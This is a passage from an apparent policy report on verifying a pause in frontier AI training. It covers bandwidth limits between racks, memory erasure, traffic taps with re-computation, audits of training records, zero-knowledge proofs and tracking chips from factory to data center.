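The time for an exchange is this amount of data divided by the speed of the link. Joshua Clymer, who built the satellite classifier described earlier, puts the fast links between racks at about 400 gigabytes (GB) per second. The last column shows only the time spent sending data, for an assumed training run of 10,000 steps.

| Link speed | One exchange | 10,000 exchanges |
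|---|---|---|
| 400 GB/s | 3.4 seconds | 9 hours |
| 10 MB/s | 37 hours | 43 years |
| 1 MB/s | 15.5 days | 425 years |

Serving users needs far less bandwidth than training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume that each chip handles up to 10,000 tokens a second, at about two bytes per token. A rack of 72 chips then needs 72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes, or about 1.4 megabytes (MB), per second. A limit of 10 MB/s would allow this traffic and still rule out ordinary training on many racks. Low-communication training is the obvious threat to this limit, since exchanging updates once every 500 steps would cut the 425 years to about ten months.

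Researchers supervised by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) built a small version of the monitoring system as part of a research program, using two servers with two A100 GPUs each. Training sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers, while text generation averaged about 10 KB/s. The monitor raised an alarm when traffic reached 1 MB/s. It also detected a low-communication training run, which cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB but sent it in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s.

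The alarm level that worked for four chips would be too low for a full rack, which by the paper's own estimate needs 1.4 MB/s for text alone, and images need more. In the test, a server producing one image every two seconds peaked at 0.7 MB/s, already close to the alarm level. Operators that serve images, or models that work by watching a computer screen, would therefore need a higher alarm level than those that serve only text, but a higher level would also help violators.

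The limit would also make it slow to load an approved model. At 1 MB/s, copying DeepSeek-R1 onto a rack would take 15.5 days, as long as one exchange in training. The rule therefore needs an exception, such as a separate server that checks the weights against an approved list and then sends them at full speed. The inspector has to guard that server closely, because anyone who could send other weights through it could bypass the limit.

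Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their own monitor is trivial to fool, since it is software on the owner's machines and takes a reading only every 15 seconds. A physical limiter on the cable would be harder to get around, provided that inspectors found every other cable and wireless link.

Even a perfect limiter leaves two kinds of training possible. One is training inside a single rack. A rack with the power of 100 H100s would need nearly ten months to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is tolerable under most proposed limits, but a site with a thousand racks could train a thousand small models at once and learn from the results. The other is reinforcement learning, because the model's attempts at a task are only text, which a slow link can carry. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test the limiter against reinforcement learning and concede that it may not work. The operator would still have to send new weights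 to the racks periodically. A slow link makes this harder but does not prevent it if the changes are small or the model can be divided into separate pieces.

### Erasing memory at intervals

New weights that arrive slowly can build up in a server's memory until they form a whole model. Inspectors could prevent this by having the owner regularly erase the memory and reload only approved models.

The inspector also needs proof that the erasure worked. The server fills its memory with random-looking data that the inspector can reproduce. The inspector then asks for the contents of randomly chosen positions and sets a deadline too short for the server to recalculate the data or fetch it from elsewhere. If every answer is right and on time, almost no memory is left for anything else. Cankaya notes in the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that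 a server reads its own main memory in at most about 200 nanoseconds but takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds to get data from a neighboring server. That difference should be measurable, but Cankaya knows of no test that has used it to distinguish one server's memory from another's.

The erasure has to be nearly complete. A rack of 100 chips with 192 GB of memory each has 19,200 GB in total, so a hidden 1 GB model takes up only 0.005% of it. Inspectors also need to know about all the memory in the rack, including reserve space on storage drives that the server's own software can't normally reach.

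The main obstacle is how long erasure takes. Cankaya estimates that erasing the fast memory of a group of racks takes tens of minutes, and that erasing the drives inside the servers takes hours. In an early test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, erasing a rack took about a day, and more than 100 TB appears to have remained inaccessible. Moving the drives out of the racks would remove the slowest step.

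An operator could probably tolerate one erasure a day. If each took 40 minutes, it would use about 3% of the time available for serving users. But a link limited to 1 MB/s can carry 86 GB in a day, which is enough to transfer a medium-sized model. Daily erasure therefore adds little unless the link is much slower.

### Recording traffic and re-computing a sample

Limiting traffic does not reveal its content. If inspectors could confirm that every message leaving a server was an approved model's answer to a recorded question, they would know that the traffic contained no weight updates or attempts by an unapproved model. Checking every message would take about as much computing power as the original work, so proposals rely on random samples.

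The customers' questions are private and the weights are valuable, so the owner can't simply hand the recordings over. Cankaya designed a system for two governments that trust neither each other nor each other's chips:

1. Inspectors install a tap on every cable that enters or leaves a group of servers, perhaps a few hundred chips. The tap calculates a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the data.
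2. The verifier receives only the hashes. The owner keeps the recordings, along with a list of what each one contains. An optical splitter sends the owner a copy of everything the tap transmits, so the owner can check that nothing but hashes goes out.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The owner has to produce the matching recordings, and any change to them since would give a different hash.
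4. The recordings go into an isolated room inside the data center with at least three small clusters. The owner trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each runs the declared model on the recorded question and compares the result with the recorded answer.
5. If the three clusters agree, a minimal verdict leaves the room, again over a link that both sides can watch.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes taps meant to cover all the wires between a cluster and the outside world. The taps have no software to hack, and their recordings never leave the building. Checking the recordings by re-running a large model takes fast commercial chips that neither government fully trusts, so in Cankaya's design a much simpler device supervises them. The device gives the chips the input but withholds the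 recorded output, and a compromised chip can't fake a match without knowing that output.

The statistics are the same as for counting chips, so the number of checks doesn't grow with the size of the site, and a large data center needs proportionally less re-computation. If 0.01% of the recordings are false, it takes about 30,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding one. Cankaya's goal is for the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

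#### Why the same question can give a different answer

Re-computation works only if the verifier can reproduce an honest server's answer. Chips round decimal numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result. That order depends on how many users' requests the chip is processing together, which changes from moment to moment. Occasionally the difference changes a word in the answer. If the verifier excuses such mismatches, a cheat can hide information among them. In the prototypes that Clymer considered, about 1% of the output could differ without arousing suspicion.

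Cankaya argues that the owner can remove this slack by recording the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model is divided among chips, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes during normal service. With this information, Cankaya reproduced the output of a model with 4 billion weights bit for bit. The program used for this was a proof of concept and ran slowly, and nobody has yet shown the same for a large commercial service.

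Mismatches will still occur, because hardware fails and software has bugs. The parties can't tell from a mismatch alone whether it came from an accidental fault or deliberate cheating by a government. The check won't deter anyone if they excuse every mismatch as a malfunction, but the agreement won't last if they treat every one as a violation. They would have to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches and how many faults are too many.

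#### What a matching answer leaves open

A match proves that an approved model could have produced the recorded answer, but not that the chips did nothing else in the meantime. Hidden work is of little use if its results can't get out, so the system also has to block other routes, such as radio signals or fluctuations on the power line. Cankaya thinks that filters and jamming could limit these routes to about a kilobit per second. At that rate, sending out the weights of DeepSeek-R1 would take 340 years, but about 5 million tokens of text could still get out each day.

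Much of a data center's ordinary traffic is not model output but comes from engineers logging in to repair servers and programs loading files and sending status reports. Cankaya leaves open how much of this traffic an owner could make reproducible. The owner could also hide data in whatever traffic remains unexplained.

An approved model can also help train another one without breaking any of these rules. It can write solutions to thousands of programming tasks, which a hidden site could then train on. Every solution will pass re-computation because the approved model did write it. To stop this, inspectors would have to look at what the solutions were for, which is much more intrusive than checking where they came from.

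*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* tries to rule out frontier training while keeping the data center's work confidential. It argues that inference naturally divides into separate pieces, but frontier training cannot be divided this way. Each answer produced by inference depends only on fixed weights, a short input and a modest amount of computation. A training step also depends on all the steps before it, so the server has to receive or remember far more data. The paper argues that a data center could not pass its tests during a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to defeat them. If the argument holds, the verifier could check the size of the pieces without examining their contents.

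#### Proofs in place of a guarded room

Cryptography might eventually replace the isolated room. A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the weights. These proofs are slow to generate. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. But the owner would need to prove only the sampled answers, and at that speed 100 A100s could produce 3,000 proofs in under seven hours.

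*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends sampled proofs to models with up to 70 billion weights. Its proofs cover a standardized version of the calculation and allow the output to differ within a range of approximation. They also give no evidence that the original calculation ran on the owner's chips. A verifier would still need taps to connect the proof to what the data center sent.

### How strict the checks would have to be

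Clymer has estimated how well these checks would have to work to stop a determined developer. He assumes that 95% of the developer's computing power is at monitored sites and 5% at hidden ones. The monitored chips secretly write attempts for reinforcement learning, and the hidden chips use the best of them to update the weights. With today's training methods, he thinks that meeting any one of three targets would probably make this impractical:

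- **Accounting for the work:** the verifier shows that declared inference takes up more than 95% of the computation or memory on the monitored servers. The remaining 5% would add little to what the hidden site can already do.
- **Erasing memory every few minutes:** at 100 KB/s, a 3 GB piece of an updated model takes more than eight hours to arrive, so it would never be complete.
- **Leaving less than 0.01% of output unexplained:** reinforcement learning still works if the developer discards most of the attempts, but results begin to suffer when it keeps only one in 16. Keeping one in 10,000 goes far beyond published practice.

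The last target, 0.01%, is a hundred times stricter than the 1% in the prototypes. For a rack that sends 100 KB/s, 1% of its output is 86 MB a day, or about 43 million tokens, and 0.01% is about 430,000 tokens.

Clymer estimated that developers would need at least a year to find ways around such measures, unless AI was rapidly speeding up their research. Governments could use that time to develop security features for the chips themselves. He knew of no prototype that met any of the targets, and concluded that without them training would hardly slow. He later became more optimistic and wrote that memory checks and re-computation were probably workable at short notice.

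The tests described above only partly support that optimism. Exact re-computation would meet the 0.01% target if Cankaya's result carries over from a small model to a commercial service. Erasure is much further off, because it takes tens of minutes and would have to happen every few minutes. Power meters alone aren't enough, since even the most favorable case in Kimpson and colleagues leaves 5.9% of capacity unexplained. Clymer's year is also less certain than it looks, because Claude already writes so much of Anthropic's code.

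### Security features on the chip

A chip that could report reliably on its own work would make most of this equipment unnecessary. Some processors already have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can sign a statement about the code it is running. Rahman and Tajdari ask for something simpler for their classifier: the chip's readings must come from a source the owner can't alter, the chip must sign them so that nobody can substitute old ones, and the monitoring program must start in a state the verifier can confirm. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the tamper-resistant hardware and firmware for this don't exist yet.

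Cankaya advises against waiting for a chip that two rival states both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can build in a backdoor by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors, without adding circuits, and that even an electron microscope would hardly reveal it. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. China would have particular reason to doubt a security feature designed by Nvidia, and the United States would have similar reason to doubt one from Huawei.

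New features would also reach only new chips, which take years to design and produce. The features could still be useful sooner within one country, where a government that trusts its own suppliers could use signed readings to check companies, even if no foreign government would accept those readings as proof.

### Readiness, cost and trust

| Check | Readiness | Cost to permitted use | What the verifier has to trust |
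|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in chip readings | Available now, but easy to forge | Almost none | The owner's chips and software |
| Power sensor outside the chip | Tested on one chip | Almost none | The sensor and whoever guards it |
| Slower links between racks | Small prototype; Clymer thinks a secure version needs a year at most | Low for text, higher for images | The limiter, and that no other links exist |
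| Memory erasure | Early tests, still far too slow | Service stops during each erasure | The inventory of all memory in the rack |
| Taps and re-computation | Design, with some parts tested | Goal of under 10% of hardware cost | Its own devices and physical security |
| Security features on the chip | Probably years away | Low once installed | The chip's designer and manufacturer |

Slowing the links is the best first step, because it requires no access to data and directly obstructs the largest training runs. Taps and re-computation provide the strongest evidence, but they require the most equipment in the data center, and the owner has to accept that some of it belongs to a rival.

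Researchers disagree about whether the coarser measurements could be enough. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that chip readings are a viable basis for monitoring and that the defender has the advantage, provided the hardware is secure. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call link limits promising but want much more testing. Gargiulo and Kulp present their power sensor as an additional layer of defense. Cankaya expects that totals, such as the FLOP used in training or the share of chips doing inference, will not be enough to guard against covert development, and wants evidence that can identify each run of a model.

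Part of the disagreement comes from different goals. Cankaya has in mind an agreement that also controls which models a company may run and what it may use them for, and no power meter could check that. Coarse measurements may well be enough for a pause that prohibits only large pretraining runs, since such a run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks and would have to evade both the classifier and the link limits. These measurements are much weaker against reinforcement learning, which none of the classifier or link experiments has tested in the form that laboratories now use. A verifier who could detect only pretraining would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

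## Auditing the training that a pause still permits

Most proposals for a pause leave training below some limit legal, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also exempts narrow systems. One reason is that small models do a lot of good and little harm. The other is that policing small training runs would mean watching what people do on their own computers, as Shavit (2023) argued in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, and governments should not want to do that.

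A violator could also disguise prohibited training as permitted training. A declared run of 10^23 FLOP might be one stage of a run a hundred times larger, and a model declared as a biology tool might be learning to write software. The inspector therefore has to check the owner's account of how much computation the run used, which weights it started from, and what data and methods went into it.

### Shavit's design

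Shavit worked out how a verifier could do this without seeing the owner's data or weights:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) interrupts the work and copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding. If the owner knew the moment in advance, it could load fake weights just before.
2. The firmware computes a hash of the copy. It stores this fingerprint on the chip or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The owner keeps the copy.
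3. The owner also keeps a record of the whole run: the code and settings, the data in the order the model received it, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the model saved at intervals. The verifier receives only hashes of these.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register, check them for tampering and read the stored fingerprints.
5. For each fingerprint, the owner has to produce a training record that explains it. The owner loads the real files onto a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to a later one, and compares the result with the fingerprinted weights. It reports only whether they match.
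6. The same cluster checks the record against the rules, for instance on total compute.

A fingerprint covers only a fragment of the model, but the fragment contains millions or billions of numbers. Shavit thought it plausible, though unproven, that nobody could fake a training history that led to exactly those numbers.

The number of chips to inspect comes from the sampling formula used for counting chips, adjusted for the chance that a chip took no snapshot during the run. Shavit wanted a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, that takes about 60 inspections a year for a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP and about 770 for 10^25. The same formula gives about 7,600 for 10^24 and 76,000 for 10^23, so the method is practical for high limits but not for the lowest ones. A violator who trains slowly on fewer chips lowers the chance of detection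 by less than 5%, because each chip goes through more rounds of inspection.

These figures apply only to runs of at least twice the limit, because snapshots taken before the model passed the limit look legal. Detecting a violation thirty days after the run ends is also too late for a pause, because the owner could already have copied the model. Shavit proposes setting the alarm at a fraction of the limit and inspecting continuously, which raises the number of inspections in proportion.

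### What the design needed and what exists now

The snapshots need new firmware, and chips that run only approved firmware, block a return to older versions and reveal tampering. Chips already have some of these protections for ordinary security reasons. Even so, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concluded in 2025 that, without much more research, it would probably still be possible to circumvent on-chip checks, and that owners might have to replace insecure chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes adding a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips, and estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

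Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang wrote in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that there was not yet any technical way to check a developer's claims about training. They expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years. Their design replaces Shavit's snapshots with hashes that the owner's software computes during training. It also uses taps on the network cables to give the verifier independent evidence.

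Shavit also had no reliable way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, and so had to exempt some chips. Rahman and Tajdari, and Gargiulo and Kulp, have since built classifiers that could reduce this problem. As of 2025, the mutually trusted cluster still needed to be built.

### Catching a false training record

Re-running all the training would take a verifier as much compute as the developers used. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) therefore looked for tests that need little enough compute to apply to the whole training record, so that the verifier has to re-run only a few segments. They call the problem of showing that a particular dataset produced a particular model "proof of training data".

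One of their tools derives the starting weights and the order of the data from a random seed, which the owner has to calculate from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single character of the data changes the seed and therefore the whole order. This prevents the owner from arranging data, or choosing convenient starting weights, to make a false run appear to end at the real model.

Another tool uses the fact that a model does unusually well on text it has just seen:

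**memorization of an example = average loss on unseen text − loss on that example**

Memorization jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on an example and then fades. If the record puts a set of documents in the twelfth segment, the jump should appear at the twelfth checkpoint. Sampling 1% of the data is enough to see the pattern, and the new tests together use about 1.3% of the original training compute.

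Choi and colleagues tried to fool these tests with a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2. When they joined the records of two different runs, the weights jumped at the join and the later checkpoints hadn't memorized the earlier data. Blending the two models to smooth out the jump produced checkpoints that hadn't memorized the right text. Undeclared extra data was harder to detect, because the verifier can't test for text it doesn't have. Adding 5% computer code to one segment moved the weights further than usual, and re-running the segment exposed it. A modest addition to a few segments could still escape detection, as could the handful of examples needed to plant a backdoor.

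The training code can also be deceptive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes code that appears to train a model but actually reads finished weights hidden in the "data". It suggests requiring the code to have the normal structure of training, in which each step adds a simple function of the calculated changes to the old weights. If the owner declares that a model is narrow, the trusted cluster could also compare word frequencies in a sample of the data with those expected for the declared purpose, or have another AI model read the sample.

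### Why an honest re-run may not match

Re-running a segment normally gives slightly different weights, because of the same rounding differences that complicate the re-computation of inference. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

The second sum loses the 1 because the format can't represent −65,503 and rounds it to −65,504. Different chips add in different orders. For one short calculation, Nvidia's A100 returned 0.0020 and its L40S returned 0. Such differences build up in training because each step starts from the weights produced by the previous step.

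Choi and colleagues accept a re-run if its checkpoint is close enough to the recorded one. They divide the distance between the two checkpoints by the average distance the weights moved during the segment, and pass the segment if the result is below a set tolerance. A tolerance loose enough to pass every honest owner also leaves room for small hidden changes.

Researchers have since found several ways to get an exact match:

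- *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) has the owner round its results and record which way it rounded the borderline cases, so that an auditor with a different chip can copy those choices. The record takes up a lot of storage.
- Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, made all types of chip add in the same order. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100s and published everything needed to replay any step, bit for bit, on a single ordinary machine. Training ran at about a fifth of the normal speed.
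- Badash and colleagues leave the owner's run alone and imitate the GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor. They got a perfect match in every test on three generations of Nvidia chips, but only for matrix multiplication, which is most of the work in training but not all of it.

Getting an exact match slows training much less if the verifier uses the same type of chip as the owner. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues made training repeatable on eight H100s with a slowdown of only 1.6% to 8.2%. A government that refuses to rely on its rival's type of chip would have to ask for the fivefold slowdown or complete the work that Badash and colleagues began.

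Open-1B is the best evidence so far that exact audits work in practice, but it is a small model. Its reported speed and utilization imply that its training used about 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than half the monitoring threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft.

### An audit of a 10^23 FLOP run

Suppose a company declares a run of 10^23 FLOP on 100 H100s. At 40% utilization, the run should take 29 days. If the chips were busy for 58 days, the company has to explain the other 29. At $2 per chip-hour, the price that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use, the 29-day run costs about $140,000.

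The company saves 1,000 checkpoints, which divide the run into 1,000 segments of 10^20 FLOP each. For a model with 10 billion weights, each checkpoint takes up to 160 GB, so the company must store up to 160 TB. The verifier picks 30 segments at random, or 3% of the run, and re-runs them on the trusted cluster. Re-running them uses 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which takes one server with eight H100s 11 days and costs about $4,200.

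The table shows the chance of catching at least one false segment, assuming that a re-run always exposes one.

| False segments out of 1,000 | Chance of detection with 30 re-runs | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance | Cost of those re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 29 | $4,100 |
| 10 | 26% | 258 | $36,000 |
| 1 | 3% | 950 | $133,000 |

Random re-runs are good at catching a record that is false throughout but very poor at catching a single false segment, which is all the company needs to join two runs. It could record the start of a permitted run, use the false segment to switch to a model that it trained elsewhere on forbidden data, and record the rest accurately. The other 999 segments would pass.

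The verifier therefore also needs the cheap tests, which cover every segment and would cost about $1,800 here. They pick out suspicious segments for re-running, and the whole audit still costs less than 5% as much as the run. But the chance of catching a single join depends on how well those tests work at this scale. Choi and colleagues tried their attacks on a GPT-2 run that took roughly 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, about 15,000 times less than this one. They did find that memorization is clearer in larger models, though it seems to weaken near the end of training.

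For permitted runs of this size, even Open-1B's fivefold slowdown might be acceptable. It would raise the company's bill from $140,000 to $700,000. The same slowdown would raise the bill for a run of 10^26 FLOP from $140 million to $700 million.

### One long run declared as many short ones

A company can also break the limit without falsifying any segment. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, it could train a model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the legal maximum, by splitting the training into just over 1,000 runs, each starting from the previous run's weights. Each run would use slightly less than 10^22 FLOP, so it would need no approval, and would take about seven hours on 1,000 H100s. An auditor who checked only one of these runs would find an accurate record and no violation.

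Shavit would solve this by requiring every run to start from random weights that a public procedure generates from a short seed. The verifier can repeat the procedure and so detect a run that starts from a partly trained model. But this rule would also ban further training of existing models, which the parties to a pause may want to allow within limits.

To allow it, the agreement would have to link the records. Each record would include a hash of the starting weights, which must match either the final weights in an earlier record or a model registered when the pause began. The verifier could then add up the compute:

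**total for a model = FLOP in this run + total for the model it started from**

In the example, the total would reach 10^24 FLOP after slightly more than 100 runs, and the next run would be illegal. If a developer merged two models, the total would have to include the compute used to train both. For models that predate the pause, the parties could start the count at zero and apply a separate, lower limit, as the draft does for post-training.

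Linking works only if small runs leave records too, even those that need no approval. Shavit reached the same conclusion by considering how chips would be inspected. A fragment of weights doesn't show whether it came from a long run or a short one, so the owner needs a record of every run that used a sampled chip. For the smallest runs, the hashes of the first and last weights and a count of chip-hours might be enough, with the full record kept in case of an audit.

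A developer could also pass on the benefit of earlier training by having one model write the text that trains the next. The new model's starting weights would then be random, so the chain of hashes would not reveal the earlier training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that owners trace a random sample of their data to its source and, for AI-generated data, hand over the program that produced it. The parties would still have to decide how much of the first model's compute to count toward the second.

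### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

All of these audits need a cluster that both sides trust with the owner's secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove that need, as they might for checks on inference. The owner turns a calculation into a large set of equations and produces a short certificate that passes a mathematical check only if the equations hold, apart from a negligible chance of error. The verifier learns that the declared training step leads from one hashed set of weights to the next, but nothing about the weights, the data or the code.

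Until recently this looked hopeless for large models. Existing proof systems replace the GPU's rounded decimal arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed. They are also so slow that they would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, according to an estimate reported in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

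Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only samples of the computation, in the GPU's own arithmetic. Before training, the owner publishes hashes of the procedure, the dataset and the initial weights. During training, the owner's software hashes six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, while the taps hash the traffic between servers. Once these hashes are fixed, the auditor picks a step and, for example, 4,605 random entries in one of that step's results. The owner repeats the step and proves that those entries are correct. If 1% of the entries in that result were wrong, the chance that the sample contained none of them would be about 10^−20.

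Each proof can also carry a running total of FLOP, so that the proof fails if the run exceeds its declared maximum. Some violations can be detected with very few checks. For example, if the owner secretly trained on twice the declared amount of data, seven random checks of the inputs would have a 99% chance of revealing it.

The main figures are a single-digit percentage overhead and a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029. Only one of the numbers behind them is a direct measurement of training. The projections are for a model with 405 billion weights and a $100 million training budget.

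| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from making training repeatable | 1.6% to 8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight H100s |
| Slowdown from hashing | 0.5% to 1.5% | Projected for improved software |
| Proof of one complete training step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | Projected |
| All proofs during the run | About $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget | Projected |
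| Total cost to the owner | About 2% to 10% | Projected from the figures above |

The measured slowdown grows with the length of text the model processes at once, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192, so it could be higher for longer texts. The test left out a common way of dividing each layer among several chips. The existing settings for making that method repeatable cut the data rate between chips by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom software to recover most of the loss, but they haven't built it.

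They list 13 open problems. Three concern the proofs themselves, two concern repeatable training, four concern the monitoring hardware, and three concern extending the method to other kinds of training. The last is building a tool that translates ordinary training code into the format the proofs need. The riskiest problem is producing a proof of the backward pass. Nobody has done this in the GPU's own arithmetic for a language model with even a million weights, and if it is impossible, the design would have to change. Chip faults are also a problem, because a large run might suffer 100 to 1,000 silent errors, and a careful cheat could disguise changes as faults.

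So much is unproven that negotiators cannot rely on the 36 months, which are a target for a research program. A pause that began in the next two years would have to use re-runs on a guarded cluster.

None of these methods covers reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues' fixed data order can't work for it, because the model produces its own training data as it trains. Open-1B covers only pretraining, and the zero-knowledge design excludes reinforcement learning, training across several sites, and models that send each token to only some of their weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest recording the random seeds behind the model's attempts so that a verifier could regenerate the attempts. They would start with tasks that a fixed rule can grade, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Until somebody builds this, an inspector enforcing Scher and colleagues' limit of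 10^23 FLOP on post-training has little evidence to use except the number of chip-hours.

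## Tracking chips from factory to data center

A count of chip-hours covers only the chips that the verifier knows about. To rule out training anywhere else, the verifier has to track new chips from the factory to the data center and account for the millions that companies sold before tracking began. New chips are much easier to track because a few companies make all the parts and already keep records of what they produce.

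### From the wafer to the scrap heap

An AI chip starts as a pattern on a silicon wafer, a thin disc that the factory cuts into pieces called dies. An H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, so about 60 fit on a standard wafer. Another company supplies high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips fast enough to keep the processor supplied with data. A packaging plant mounts the die and five working memory stacks on a common base and tests the finished chip. A server maker then typically puts eight chips in a server and sells it to a data center owner, directly or through a dealer.

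| Step | Who could record it | What an inspector would compare |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Chip factory | Wafers started, with good dies and scrapped dies |
| Memory | Memory maker | Stacks shipped, with stacks the packaging plant received |
| Packaging and testing | Packaging plant | Dies and stacks received, with finished chips and scrap |
| Server assembly | Server maker | Chips received, with the serial numbers inside each server |
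| Sale and export | Seller, shipper and customs | Invoice, shipping record and the buyer's receipt |
| Installation | Data center owner | Servers delivered, with chips in the racks |
| Resale | Both owners | Chips that left one site, with chips that reached the other |
| Destruction | Owner and recycler, with an inspector present | Serial numbers on the remains, with the register |

The easiest figure to falsify early in the chain is the yield, the share of dies that work. Every wafer has some defective dies, and only the factory knows how many. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with 60 dies each and 70% of the dies work. If it reports 65%, it can hide 30,000 good dies, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. But those dies are useless without 150,000 memory stacks from another company and a packaging line to join the dies and stacks. An inspector who compares the records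 of the factory, the memory supplier and the packaging line would catch the factory unless the other two had also falsified theirs. The inspector also needs a parts list for each chip model, since Nvidia's newer B200 has two dies and eight memory stacks.

Chip records get weaker after the sale, when chips pass from a few companies that handle them in bulk to thousands of owners who install, repair, lend and resell them. Many of these owners have never had a reason to track individual chips. Scrap is a particular problem, because an owner with 100,000 chips who writes off 1% a year could divert those 1,000 chips unless inspectors see the remains.

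### Why new production is easier to control

Only ASML of the Netherlands makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory for leading AI chips: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. TSMC fabricates about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Board. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative with comparable scale or yield.

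The proposed control scheme relies on the fact that only a few plants make AI chips. The parties to the agreement would track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a monitored facility. They would normally refuse to transfer chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the agreement, and would halt production at any factory they couldn't track. If tracking failed altogether, they could stop making AI chips, which is feasible because few plants would have to close.

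Lowering the compute limit also weakens production tracking less than it weakens the search for buildings, because a factory can record every chip it makes, however few a violator needs. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that theft in transit becomes more useful to a violator who needs fewer chips. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today. Simpler chips might suffice under a lower limit, but a factory making them would still be larger and easier to find than the data center it supplied.

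The main gap in tracking is China, because a count at TSMC would miss the AI chips that Huawei designs and the Chinese company SMIC makes without ASML's most advanced machines. Inspectors would need access to SMIC if China joined the pause. Otherwise, the other parties would have to estimate SMIC's output from outside.

Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track production, but only three would send inspectors into chip factories. Without inspectors, the chip count depends on what manufacturers report. Allies may accept this, but China would hardly trust TSMC's figures, and the United States wouldn't trust SMIC's. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident only about technical feasibility. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic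 enforcement.

### A chip registry

A registry would connect these records by extending each country's register of clusters back to the factory. The packaging plant could open an entry for each chip at the final test and record the public half of the chip's cryptographic key, which is all an inspector needs to check the chip's identity years later.

At each count, the registry would have to balance:

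**missing chips = chips at the last count + new arrivals − departures − certified destruction − chips present now**

Suppose a country starts the year with 1,000,000 registered chips, receives 200,000, sends none abroad and destroys 10,000 in front of inspectors. It should have 1,190,000. If it has only 1,189,000, 1,000 chips, or 0.08%, are missing. Estimating the total wouldn't reveal a gap that small, but the random sampling used at a single site also works for a whole country. About 3,600 random checks would have a 95% chance of selecting at least one missing chip, though the sample can't include chips that were never registered.

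### Chips sold before the count began

Koopmanschap and Barten used a version of Epoch AI's estimate that put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million and leave about a million unaccounted for. They take that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

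The limit is rough mainly because the total is an estimate. A 5% error in the 20.2 million would be as large as the entire unexplained million. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. A company known to own a million chips could put 50,000 in an undeclared building, and none of them would count as unexplained. A government could also gather chips from several known companies. On the other hand, the limit assumes that one violator holds all the missing chips in one place, while many of them probably belong to small firms and universities that aren't hiding anything.

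The stock has also grown since then, to an estimated 34 to 41 million H100-equivalents, about double the earlier figure. This estimate is based on the sites on Epoch's map in December 2026, with nearly 16 GW and an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power, and assumes 0.84 to 1 kW per H100-equivalent. The true range is wider because the 46% is uncertain. If the shares haven't changed, roughly 8 million H100-equivalents now lack an identified owner, and nearly 2 million would still lack one after further tracing.

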